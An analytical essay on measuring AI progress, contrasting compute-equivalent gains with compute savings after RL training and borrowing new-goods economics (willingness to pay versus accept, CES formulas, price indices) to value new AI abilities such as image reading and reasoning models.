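Some evidence suggests that this happens. The survey reports that ProRL, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer, kept expanding the set of solvable problems on some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike its training tasks, but levelled off on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore stay flat or fall even when the model learns to solve new ones.

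*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal model features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly active by the end, and concludes that training built them from scratch. This is weaker evidence about what the base model could do, because a feature that is inactive on average could still be active in the one attempt in a thousand that succeeds.

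Two results from late 2026 seem to conflict. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models on physics and mathematics. He counted a problem that the trained model solved as newly within reach if the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, then subtracted the problems that only the base model solved. This net gain added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores. Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight 43 percent of the time. Yang therefore checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, by taking more samples or reading the solutions. Only about five (3.5 percent) held up as newly within reach.

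Much of the improvement Yang found came from models finishing their answers within the token limit, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. On problems where training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the base models scored 0.44 and the trained models 0.68. With sixteen times as many tokens, the base models scored 0.80. On problems where training had helped at 8,000 tokens, a longer limit raised the base models' score from 0.38 to 0.59, still short of the trained models' 0.65. For ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, finishing within the limit accounted for the whole gain on physics at the limit used in its training. A longer limit is more compute, so a finite multiple of the base model's compute can match this part of the gain.

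The other result comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The starting model had already learned from worked examples. Given up to 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the trained model solved 96.3 percent and the starting model solved 85.7 percent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not and missed only one that the starting model solved, a difference too lopsided to be due to chance alone.

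Still, 256 failures do not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 8 percent of the time. The gap between the two models in *AuXSpec* also narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points as the number of attempts rose from 128 to 256. If it kept shrinking by the same amount with each doubling, it would close at around 5,500 attempts. This is another extrapolation, and the starting model may level off before then.

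The two studies' results may differ mainly because their models started with different abilities. Yang's base models had already learned to reason at length, mostly from the answers of stronger models, and had plenty of mathematics to learn from. Writing formal specifications is a more specialised skill. *AuXSpec* cites a finding that prolonged training expands the set of solvable problems most where the starting model is weak, and the survey attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suits the task. The largest models in these comparisons have about 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that leading laboratories train.

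Yue and colleagues found that a model can gain new ways of reasoning through distillation, which trains it on a stronger model's answers. The improvement comes with new information, as it does when a model gains access to images or a search engine. The original model would not produce the stronger model's solutions by making more attempts, except by luck.

Even when the base model has a reasonable chance of success, many attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), repeated attempts and a search by a checking program are most valuable on problems the model solves only occasionally. A program can test code or check a formal proof, so a user can pay for 100 attempts and keep the one that works. For a medical diagnosis or a business plan, 100 attempts may include a good answer that the user has no way to identify.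 The base model then has a finite cost per correct answer on a benchmark, where the examiner already knows the solution, but the user could not buy a correct answer at that price.

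## Two directions of comparison, one infinite and one finite

Even if an older AI method could never match a newer one's best result, the newer method can usually match the older one's. So whether the newer method's advantage is infinite depends partly on which method's result is the target.

Suppose a laboratory has a compute budget of C. The compute-equivalent gain, g, is how many times that budget the older method would need to match the newer method's result with C. The compute saving, h, is the factor by which the laboratory can cut its compute if it uses the newer method only to match the older method's result with C.

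### The same two curves read both ways

Suppose the older method scores 70C/(C + 1) on some test and the newer method scores 100C/(C + 1). As C grows, both scores rise quickly at first and then level off, the older method's toward 70 and the newer method's toward 100.

With one unit of compute, the older method scores 35 and the newer one scores 50. The older method needs 2.5 units to score 50, so g is 2.5. The newer method needs about 0.54 units to score 35, so h is 1/0.54, or about 1.86. Solving the same equations for any budget gives

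g = 10 / (7 − 3C), if C is below 7/3,

h = (10 + 3C) / 7.

| Compute, C | Older method's score | Newer method's score | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 56 | 80 | Infinite | 3.14 |
| 20 | 66.7 | 95.2 | Infinite | 10 |

The newer method reaches 70 with 7/3 units of compute, or about 2.33, and from there on g is infinite. The saving, h, is finite at every budget but has no upper limit. Once the older method has nearly levelled off, more compute barely improves its score, and the newer method can match that score with less than 2.33 units however much compute the older method uses. A very large h may therefore mean only that the older method was wasting most of its compute.

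The number 10 appears in both columns because both entries compare the same two training runs. The newer method scores 66.7 with 2 units, and the older one scores 66.7 with 20. Starting from the newer run, g is 10 at a budget of 2. Starting from the older run, h is 10 at a budget of 20. If the newer method's advantage were the same at every score, g and h would be equal at every budget.

g and h can differ a lot even when neither method has a ceiling that the other lacks. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues published for the LSTM and the Transformer, g is about 540 and h is about 94 at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, although both figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. Davidson and colleagues defined "compute-equivalent gain" as g, but Gundlach and colleagues use the term for h.

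The saving also has a weakness, because it requires the newer method to be able to match the older one. Yue and colleagues found that base models given many attempts could solve some problems that their trained versions could not. On a test made up of such problems, the trained model might never match the base model, and h would be zero.

### What a household would accept and what it would pay

Economists value a new product in both directions too. They can ask a household that has the product for the smallest payment it would accept to go without, or ask a household that lacks the product for the most it would pay to get it. Carson and Hanemann (2006), in *Contingent Valuation*, express both amounts with the expenditure function. Let y be the household's income, u₀ its well-being without the product and u₁ its well-being with it. As before, p is the list of actual prices, and p\* is the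 same list with the product at its reservation price. Then

willingness to accept = e(p\*, u₁) − y,

willingness to pay = y − e(p, u₀).

Willingness to pay can't exceed income, because the household has nothing more to give, but willingness to accept has no such limit, because someone else provides the money. The choice experiments with Facebook measured willingness to accept, which is one reason some people could refuse every offer.

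The two amounts can be far apart for the household that buys beef and chicken. It has $80 to spend and likes the two meats equally, and each costs $4 a pound. The table shows how much access to beef is worth to the household for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution.

| σ | Most it would pay for access to beef | Least it would accept to go without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12.73 | $15.14 |
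| 2 | $40 | $80 |
| 1.5 | $60 | $240 |
| 1.1 | $79.92 | $81,840 |
| 1 | $80 | No amount is enough |

When chicken is a good substitute for beef, a household's willingness to pay and willingness to accept are close. As chicken becomes a worse substitute, the first approaches the household's whole budget and the second grows without limit.

The AI example has the same structure if we treat compute as income and the test score as well-being. Without the newer method, the laboratory would need (g − 1)C more compute to match its score. With the newer method, the laboratory could give up (1 − 1/h)C and still match the older method's score. At a budget of 2 units, it would need 18 more units in the first case and could give up about 1.1 in the second. At a budget of 4, no amount of extra compute would be enough in the first case, but in the second the laboratory could give up about 2.7 units, an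 amount that is limited by the 4 units it has.

This comparison covers only the arithmetic. A score on one test is a poor measure of well-being, and a laboratory may have no use for the older method's result.

### Why poor substitutes widen the gap

Economists used to expect the two amounts to be close for most products, because gaining or losing something a household spends little of its income on should barely affect how rich the household is. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that this reasoning leaves out substitution. For goods that come in amounts people can't choose, such as clean air, the size of the gap depends on how strongly demand for the good rises with income, divided by how easily other goods can replace it. Depending on the substitutes, the gap can range from zero to infinity.

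Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, tested this with 142 students at Iowa State University. Some started with a small piece of candy and bid for a full-size candy bar. Others started with the bar and named the price they would accept to swap it for the small piece. In the first round, the average bid was 40 cents and the average asking price was 51 cents. By the fifth round, after the students had seen the results of earlier auctions, the averages were 39 and 37 cents.

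The students then took part in similar auctions for a safer lunch. Some had food with an ordinary risk of contamination and could pay to exchange it for food screened for a particular germ. Others had the screened food and could accept money to eat the ordinary kind. Health has no close substitute, so Hanemann's result predicts a lasting gap between offers and demands. After 16 rounds and with full information about the risk, students offered an average of 86 cents for food screened for *Campylobacter*, while those who already had it demanded $3.03 to give it up. For *Salmonella*, the figures were 55 cents and $1.62. For two other germs, the gap in the last rounds was larger but not statistically significant, because the demands varied so much.

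Poor substitutes probably don't explain most of the gaps that researchers observe. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, collected 45 studies and found that people asked for about seven times as much to give something up as others would pay for it. They tested Hanemann's explanation with a relation derived by the economist Robert Sugden. Suppose someone accepts a payment to go without a product. That person is now exactly as well off as with the product and no payment, so they would hand over the whole payment to get the product back. In other words, their willingness to pay has risen to equal the payment. This implies that

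increase in willingness to pay per extra dollar of income ≈ 1 − (willingness to pay / willingness to accept).

If people ask three times as much to give up a coffee mug as they would pay for one, the right-hand side is two-thirds. Someone who won $100 in a lottery would then be willing to spend another $67 on the mug, which is absurd. For the household with σ = 2, the relation gives a half, which is reasonable because beef takes half its budget. Horowitz and McConnell conclude that the standard theory can't account for gaps as large as the studies found. People may also dislike parting with things they own.

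Sugden's relation also links g and h. A laboratory with 2 units of compute would need 18 more to make up for losing the newer method. If it had 20 units and the newer method, it could give up 18 and still match the older method's score at 20 units. The difference between g and h comes entirely from the shapes of the two curves, since no reluctance to part with anything is involved.

How well one thing currently replaces another doesn't show whether the gap between them is finite. Doubling the older method's compute from 1 unit to 2 raises its score from 35 to 46.7, which gives little sign that the score will never pass 70.

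### The cost of supplying an ability and its value

"No amount of compute would be enough" describes supply, meaning what the older method could produce, whereas a reservation price describes what buyers would pay.

A price index can cover either buyers, as the cost-of-living index does, or sellers, as an index of producers' output does. Franklin Fisher and Karl Shell's 1972 book on the theory of price indices has a separate essay on each. If Hicks's reasoning about buyers is applied to producers, the missing price of a good is the one at which firms would have chosen to make none of it.

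The two prices can be very different. The product that launched at $4 had a reservation price of $10. If firms could have made it only for $50 a unit before the launch, nobody would have bought it, so nobody would have made it. If firms had not known how to make it at all, no price would have been high enough to get them to make even one unit, so its supply price would have been infinite. In both cases the household would have gained the same $18 when the product arrived at $4, because it would never have paid more than $10 for a unit.

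A good can therefore have an infinite production cost and a finite value. Its value is infinite only if demand for it also has no limit, as in a household that can't do without beef. Similarly, an infinite g means that the older method could not supply an ability, but it doesn't measure how much anyone would give up to have it.

The choice of technology also matters on the supply side. Suppose that, with the methods available at launch, firms would stop making the product if its price fell below $3. With the older methods, they would not have made it at any price.

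### Which direction published estimates use

The best-known measurements of progress in AI methods show how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. Hernandez and Brown found that EfficientNet-b0, the network with the largest saving, reached AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the training compute. It needed about one twenty-second as many passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. They compared in the same direction for translation, where the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with one sixty-first of the compute.

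The 44-fold saving depends on how long AlexNet trained after its accuracy had nearly levelled off. It reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 passes through the images and 79.1 percent after all 90. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the saving would have been 30-fold if training had stopped at 62 passes, so the last 0.3 percentage points of accuracy raised the measured saving by nearly 50 percent.

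Measuring a saving can also disadvantage the newer method, since its designers usually tune it for final performance and not for the lower score used in the comparison. Hernandez and Brown often found a saving two to four times as large after smoothing the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, even though this barely changed its final accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility, that a method could do worse than the older one at small scale but better at large scale. A comparison at small scale would give such a method an h below 1.

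Hernandez and Brown's estimate of effective compute combines the two directions. Their thought experiment of scaling up the methods of 2012 describes g, but they multiply the growth in compute by h, the 25-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet. The result would be correct if the newer methods had the same advantage at every level of performance. They think 25 is probably too low, partly because it leaves out new capabilities, which might account for another factor of 100 or more.

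*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen for more recent language models. For each level, it tracks the models that reached it with the least compute so far. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are combined. The standard earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was a factor of about 3 a year, but it covered only the main training run. The name "catch-up" suits this kind of progress because some model must reach a level before others can reach it with less compute.

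*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year at a fixed compute budget, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. To convert this into a saving, the paper assumes that capability equals

k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by 0.297 in a year and k is 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimates of k are so uncertain that this factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

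As a check, the paper also compared individual models directly. The median saving in compute was about tenfold a year, with estimates ranging from twofold to 400-fold. The median rise in capability at fixed compute was about 0.4 units a year, with estimates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6.

The formula has no ceiling and uses the same k for older and newer methods. Under those assumptions, g equals h, and both are finite at every level. The paper notes that a new method might raise k instead of b, in which case its advantage would grow with compute, but there was too little data to test this.

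The rise in score at fixed compute doesn't need that formula, and it is finite even when g is infinite. In the worked example, the newer method's advantage at a budget of 4 units is 80 − 56 = 24 points. But a point on a test has no obvious value, which is partly why researchers converted scores into multiples of compute.

### Progress depends on the baseline

The choice of older method can matter as much as the direction. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that all use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Each model uses more compute than the last, and nothing else changes. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of two.

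In this example, nobody invents anything after the first model. The advantage over LSTMs grows only because it increases with scale and the models keep getting larger. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could keep measuring rapid progress against an old baseline while making no improvement over the models people currently use.

The discrepancy could be much larger with a new paradigm. Suppose that, with some future method, each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a hundredfold increase does with current methods. Researchers refine the new method ten times, and each refinement halves the compute it needs. Efficiency has then improved by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, when measured within the new paradigm, but by a factor of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, when measured by the compute that current methods would need to keep up. If current methods level off before reaching that capability,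 the second figure is infinite, while the first is still about 1,000.

The smaller figure, 10²⁰, is more useful to a laboratory that has already adopted the new method and wants to know how much compute its next model will need. The larger one, infinity, is closer to what a forecaster needs to predict how far AI will move beyond what current methods can do. But neither figure measures what the models would be able to do or how valuable that would be.

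### What the compute saving leaves out

The saving is finite because it leaves out everything the newer method can do above the older one's ceiling. In the worked example, a third method that followed the newer method's curve up to a score of 70 and then stopped improving would have the same h as the newer method at every budget, even though the newer method can approach 100. Likewise, Hernandez and Brown's result would still have been 44 if EfficientNet-b0 had never become more accurate than AlexNet.

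h may leave out almost all of the value of a method that unlocks a new ability. Suppose a laboratory adds image input to a text-only model without changing how much compute the model needs to learn from text. On tests of text, h is 1, which means no gain. On the test of identifying who in a photograph is wearing a hat, the text-only model guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The newer model could match that score by guessing, without any training, so calculating h would mean dividing by zero.

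On a test that mixed the two kinds of question, h would be above 1 and finite. The newer model could match the older model's total score with less training, because its correct answers about photographs would make up for weaker answers about text. But how much less training it needed would depend on how many questions about photographs the examiner had included.

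## Building a finite value for an AI method

For a method that unlocks a new ability, the compute-equivalent gain can be infinite, and the compute saving may leave out the ability. A third possible measure, drawn from the economics of new goods, is how much more a buyer would have to spend on older abilities to be as well off without the new one. Economists have used each step of this calculation for consumer goods or imports, but nobody has tested whether it extends to AI methods.

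### Five steps

Suppose an insurance company spends $10,000 a month on AI services. Older models could handle only text, so the company used them to write letters and summarise claims. Then a new training method led to models that can also read images. Each month, the company now buys 1,000 assessments of photographs of damaged cars, at $1 each, and spends the other $9,000 on text work.

1. Name the good. This is the assessment of a photograph, rather than the training method behind it. The company doesn't care how the model learned to see. If a second method gave the same result at the same price, losing the first would cost the company nothing.
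2. Name the buyer and the budget. Here they are the company and the $10,000 it spends on AI. Diewert and Feenstra note that the CES formula can describe a firm's production as well as a household's preferences, so for a company "as well off" can mean settling as many claims.
3. Replace the old cost with the reservation price. A text-only model could not assess a photograph with any amount of compute, so the old cost is infinite. But the company would not pay an infinite price. Suppose it would stop buying assessments at $3.
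4. Measure the gain from the reservation price down to the actual price. If demand falls in a straight line from 1,000 assessments at $1 to none at $3, the surplus is ½ × 1,000 × $2 = $1,000.
5. Express the gain as a ratio. Without the new models, the company would need $11,000 to do as well as it now does on $10,000. The ratio, which we can call M, is 1.1.

A company with the same budget and no access to the new models would spend the whole $10,000 on older abilities. M is the factor by which it would have to raise that spending to catch up.

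Hicks supplied the third step, and the fifth has the same form as Hausman's exact index. The first two were obvious in the cereal study, where the good was a brand of cereal and the buyer was a shopper. For AI, even the unit is hard to choose. Sellers usually charge by the token, but a newer model may use far more tokens on the same job. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) adjusts its prices using a trend in which answers to benchmark questions get about 2.2 times longer each year. A price per completed task avoids this problem. Salesforce, a business software company, already charges for its AI agents by the completed conversation (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, *Is Software Eating the World?*).

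Buyers rarely know their own reservation price. With CES preferences they don't need it, because the exact result from earlier becomes

M = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)),

where s is the share of AI spending that goes on tasks only the new method can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between abilities. If s is 0.1 and σ is 4, M is 1.04, and the insurance company would need about $10,360.

Many methods also make older abilities cheaper. Feenstra's formula covers both effects by multiplying them. If a method halves the cost of text work and adds new tasks with an M of 1.25, the same budget goes 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as far. If σ is 2, an M of 1.25 means that new tasks take 20 percent of spending. Training can also remove abilities, as Yue and colleagues found. If the method also removed the ability to do tasks that used to take 5 percent of spending, M would be 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19.

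### How much the answer moves

| Share of spending, s | σ = 4 | σ = 2 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 2.5 | 6.25 | About 9,500 |

The exponent 1/(σ − 1) is 1 when σ is 2, and 10 when σ is 1.1, so going from the second column of results to the last raises M to the tenth power. This may not matter much when s is small. But when an ability takes most of a buyer's AI spending, someone who can't tell whether σ is 1.1 or 1.5 doesn't know M to within a factor of 1,000.

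When σ is above 1, buyers spend a larger share on an ability as its price falls, so M grows after the launch. This gives a rough check on σ: if the price and the share both fall while nothing else changes, σ is below 1 and the formula doesn't apply.

M also depends on the buyer. A translation agency that never looks at photographs has an s of zero and an M of 1, so the method that helped the insurance company is worth nothing to the agency. A method has a single M only if someone decides how to average over buyers.

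We also can't multiply the Ms of different methods, as researchers multiply efficiency gains to get effective compute. If a buyer with a σ of 2 spends 30 percent of the budget on each of two new abilities, losing either one gives an M of 1.43, and 1.43 squared is 2.04. But losing both gives an M of 2.5, because when only one ability is lost, the other can partly replace it.

### When M is finite

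M is finite only if more of the older abilities can make up for the missing one. The insurance company could ask drivers to describe the damage in writing, and spend more on text models that compare the descriptions with repair records. If enough of this work would let it settle as many claims as before, M is finite. In the CES model, this requires σ to be above 1. If the company can't settle a claim without inspecting the car, extra letters and summaries won't help, and M is infinite.

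In practice the company could also pay a person to look at the photograph. Suppose this costs $50 and the result is just as good. Then the company would never pay a model more than $50, whatever σ is. The CES derivation raised the missing good's price to infinity, but here the price only has to rise to that of the fallback. If the fallback costs m times the actual price, the same algebra gives

M = [1 − s + s × m^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)),

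or m^s when σ is exactly 1. The table uses s = 0.1.

| σ | M with no fallback | M with a fallback at 50 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1.39 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 2.58 |
| 0 | Infinite | 5.90 |

In the last row, σ is zero, so the company would still buy all 1,000 assessments. They would cost $50,000 instead of $1,000, so it would need $59,000 in all. That budget pays for people as well as AI, so M no longer measures only spending on older AI abilities.

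The fallback can also be the older AI method, if it could do the job with enough compute. Suppose it would need 10²⁴ times as much. At a σ of 2, M is still 1.11, the same as with no fallback, but at a σ of 0.5, M would be about 10²².

Human labour can't serve as a fallback for abilities that people also lack. It might also be a worse fallback than it seems, because assessors would charge more if every insurer needed one at once.

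### From money to compute

M is a ratio of spending. We can read it as a ratio of computing power if three things hold:

- The price of older AI work is proportional to the compute it uses, so sellers' profit margins don't change.
- That price would stay the same if buyers wanted M times as much, which requires enough chips and electricity.
- Buyers could use that much more of the older work, with the same σ as now.

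Even then, M is a multiple of the compute used to run models, while effective compute refers to training. A company that doubles its spending on running a model gets twice as many answers of the same quality, whereas more training compute makes each answer better.

To convert M into training compute, we need to know how much more buyers would gain from the older abilities if developers trained the older models with more compute. Suppose the value of those abilities rises in proportion to training compute raised to some power a. The older method would then need M^(1/a) times the training compute to multiply that value by M. If M is 1.25, that is about 1.6 times the compute when a is 0.5, and 9.3 times when a is 0.1.

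The answer can become infinite again here. If perfect text models would be worth only 1.2 times as much to buyers as today's, no amount of training compute would make up for an M of 1.25. Developers can plot benchmark scores against training compute, but the parameter *a* depends on what buyers gain. Korinek and McKelvey describe the link between benchmark scores and economic value as uncertain.

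### How buyers respond to prices

Much of the evidence on prices and demand for AI comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied open-source models, which anyone with enough hardware can run and sell. Several companies often host the same model at different prices, so differences in model quality can't explain why one host sells more than another. When a host charged 1 percent more, it sold about 1.11 percent fewer tokens, with a standard error of 0.22.

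The elasticity estimate of 1.11 is not a suitable value for σ, because it comes from developers choosing between two hosts of the same model, while M depends on how readily they would replace one ability with another. Using it anyway, with s at 0.1, would give an M of 2.6. The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.54, so M could be anything from 1.2 to infinity.

Two hosts of the same model should be about as close substitutes as any two products in the market, so σ between abilities could be lower still. Demirer and colleagues note that demand for AI models as a whole is much less sensitive to price than demand for a single host. But their estimate uses day-to-day price differences, and a company that has built its software around one model may take months to change it, so σ could be much higher over a year or two. OpenRouter also picks the host for some customers, partly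 by price, so the estimate reflects OpenRouter's software as well as its customers' choices.

Model launches also provide evidence on substitution. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its predecessor lost almost as much use as the new model gained, and use of rivals' models barely changed. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash the same month, total use of the marketplace grew and no other model clearly lost use. However, a product can expand the market without adding any ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap, but less capable than the best models of the time, so the growth doesn't show that it was a new good while Claude was just a better version of an old one. The growth does show that buyers don't have the fixed AI budget that step 2 assumes.

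Demirer and colleagues cannot report a price change for an ability that had no earlier price. They group models by benchmark score and track the cheapest model in each group, so a group's price record begins only when a model first reaches that score. The price of models in GPT-4's class fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but this figure leaves out whatever buyers gained when the first such model appeared.

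The elasticity also depends on how broadly we define the good. Bontadini and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.39 between all of a firm's software and everything else the firm uses, and 0.54 between capital and labour. If software's elasticity stayed at 0.39 however scarce software became, no increase in staff or machinery would make up for losing all of it, and the M of software would be infinite. Both estimates are averages over nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, so they mostly describe firms before generative AI. They are still a reason for caution in the first two steps. A narrow ability within an AI budget may have a finite M even if AI as a whole, within a firm's total budget, does not.

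### What users would accept

Surveys can avoid both σ and the reservation price. Suppose someone spends E a month on AI and would need a payment of W to give up one ability while keeping the rest. Then

M = 1 + W/E.

Someone who pays $20 a month for AI tools and would want $5 to go back to tools that read only text has an M of 1.25.

The GDP-B surveys instead ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up every AI tool "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues word it. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, whose first estimate put the surplus for Americans at about $97 billion in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

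Generative AI as a whole had an M of about 1.025, not about 15, even though $97 billion is 14 times $7 billion. People who have given up every AI tool have no older AI abilities left to buy more of, so we have to compare their loss with their whole income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 to give up the tools for a month. That is about 2.5 percent of the monthly income of roughly $5,000 implied by the earlier GDP-B figures, which gives the M of 1.025. Kopecky and Greenwood's estimate for personal computers was similar, at 2 to 3 percent of consumption spending.

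Individual amounts vary widely around the averages. The median payment in March 2026 was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total.

We might learn something about new abilities from changes between surveys. From July 2025 to March 2026, the average payment rose from $98 to $124.50, the number of users rose from 98 million to 115 million, and the total surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. By the method Brynjolfsson and colleagues use to divide such increases, about $31 billion of the increase came from higher valuations, about $20 billion from more users, and about $5 billion from the interaction of the two. The $31 billion includes the value of any abilities that arrived between the two surveys, but also better performance on old tasks and the effect of people getting used to the tools, and the surveys can't separate these.

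These surveys work even for an ability that had no earlier price, because they measure a loss today and don't require a past price. Their weakness is that they measure the loss of old and new abilities together. A researcher could fix this by paying people to use only an older model for a month.

Even then, the ratio 1 + W/E would have no finite value for people who pay nothing, because their E is zero. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, cite figures of 15.5 million ChatGPT subscribers and 400 million weekly users, so about 96 percent of users paid nothing. One remedy is to set E for these users to the cost of the compute they use. Korinek and McKelvey similarly estimate national output from compute so that free use counts too.

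### Price and output indices

In a paper the Bank of Canada published in June 2026, Korinek and McKelvey estimated how fast AI output is growing in the United States. They needed a price index to separate growth in output from changes in price. For running models, they used data from Demirer and colleagues on the cheapest model in each tier of benchmark performance, and tracked prices within each tier from month to month. The price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, or 94 percent after allowing for longer answers.

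A new top tier enters their index in the month after its first model goes on sale, so that its arrival does not distort the index. This leaves out the gain from the arrival, just as the household's price index left out the gain from the arrival of fish. For training, they assume that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. This measures only saved compute, so it also leaves out new abilities.

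With these adjustments, they estimate that AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on AI computing grew by about 140 percent a year. They point to mobile phones as a precedent for large corrections. Hausman found that the official US price index for telecommunications rose 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it included mobile phones late. Yet their own index also leaves out the gain from new products.

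A brief for the Peterson Institute, an economics research organisation in Washington, presents the same estimates. In a commentary on it, Conversable Economist argues that a 2,000 percent increase in AI output need not mean a 2,000 percent increase in its value to users, who may have little use for more speed and power beyond some point. The index may therefore overstate the gain from improving existing abilities while leaving out the gain from new ones, and we don't know which error is larger.

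In a draft for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bontadini and colleagues divided the launch prices of leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026 by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On trend, the price per token fell by 24.5 percent a year before this adjustment and by 38.5 percent a year after it, with a 95 percent interval from 14 to 56 percent for the adjusted figure.

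In this index, a new ability counts as extra points on the scale. If it raises a model's score from 130 to 150, each token counts as 15 percent better, whether or not buyers want the ability. The 15 percent is arbitrary because the scale has no natural zero. Its makers set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of about 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If they had chosen 30 and 50 instead, all the models would be in the same order with the same gaps, but the improvement would be 67 percent.

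They also gave only a quarter of the usual weight to six models with high launch prices, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. They reasoned that a company that is first to offer something can charge extra until rivals catch up. The lower weight makes sense for estimating the trend in ordinary prices. But high launch prices are some of the most useful data for valuing a new ability, because everyone who paid them had a reservation price at least that high.

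Official statistics offer even less. Coyle and Poquiz find virtually no work by statistical agencies on quality change in AI services. The agencies also don't record which AI services firms buy, so their data can't provide a value for s.

### Trying it on reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, in late 2024. On the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues use, o1 raised the top score by about as much as GPT-4 had over GPT-3.5. The good here is a correct solution to a hard problem in mathematics, science or programming that earlier models got wrong. We can treat the developers on OpenRouter as the buyers and their spending on AI as the budget.

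| Input | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price | Daily prices per token for hundreds of models | Measured per token, but not per solved problem |
| Share of spending, s | Use by category and by benchmark score | Guessed |
| Elasticity, σ | 1.11 between hosts of the same model | Guessed |
| Fallback, m | Cost of an expert, or of repeated attempts by an older model | Guessed, though an experiment could measure it |

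The price fell quickly after o1 appeared. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at an average of $1.37 per million tokens, compared with $45 for GPT-4 at its launch in 2023. Bontadini and colleagues left R1 out of their trend because they saw its price as a newcomer's attempt to break into the market. R1's price belongs in a new-goods calculation because the gain is measured down to the price buyers pay.

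Spending on reasoning models would be an upper limit for s, since developers also use them for problems that older models could solve. Programming accounts for nearly half of the tokens on OpenRouter, but much of it may be routine. Most developers also don't use the most capable models. In December 2025, about 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less on the benchmark index, while the best models scored above 0.7. None of this shows which tasks an older model would have failed, so s could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5.

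The base model discussed earlier solved a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, compared with 60 percent after reasoning training. If attempts cost the same for both models and a program can check the answers, the base model is a fallback at 60 times the price per correct answer. The table shows M with that fallback.

| σ | s = 0.05 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
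| 2 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.97 |
| 1.1 | 1.18 | 2.00 | 6.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 5.52 | 19.1 |

All the values are finite, ranging from almost no gain to a nineteenfold gain. The fallback matters most in the lower right of the table. Without it, the 6.29 would be 1,024 and the bottom row would be infinite. When no program can check the answers, the fallback would be a human expert, and m would depend on what the expert charges.

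Gundlach and colleagues cited a tenfold gain in pretraining compute for reasoning models. That gain could be consistent with an M of 1.24, but only if ten times as much training compute would have made the older models' abilities 24 percent more valuable to buyers. The exponent a would then be about 0.1.

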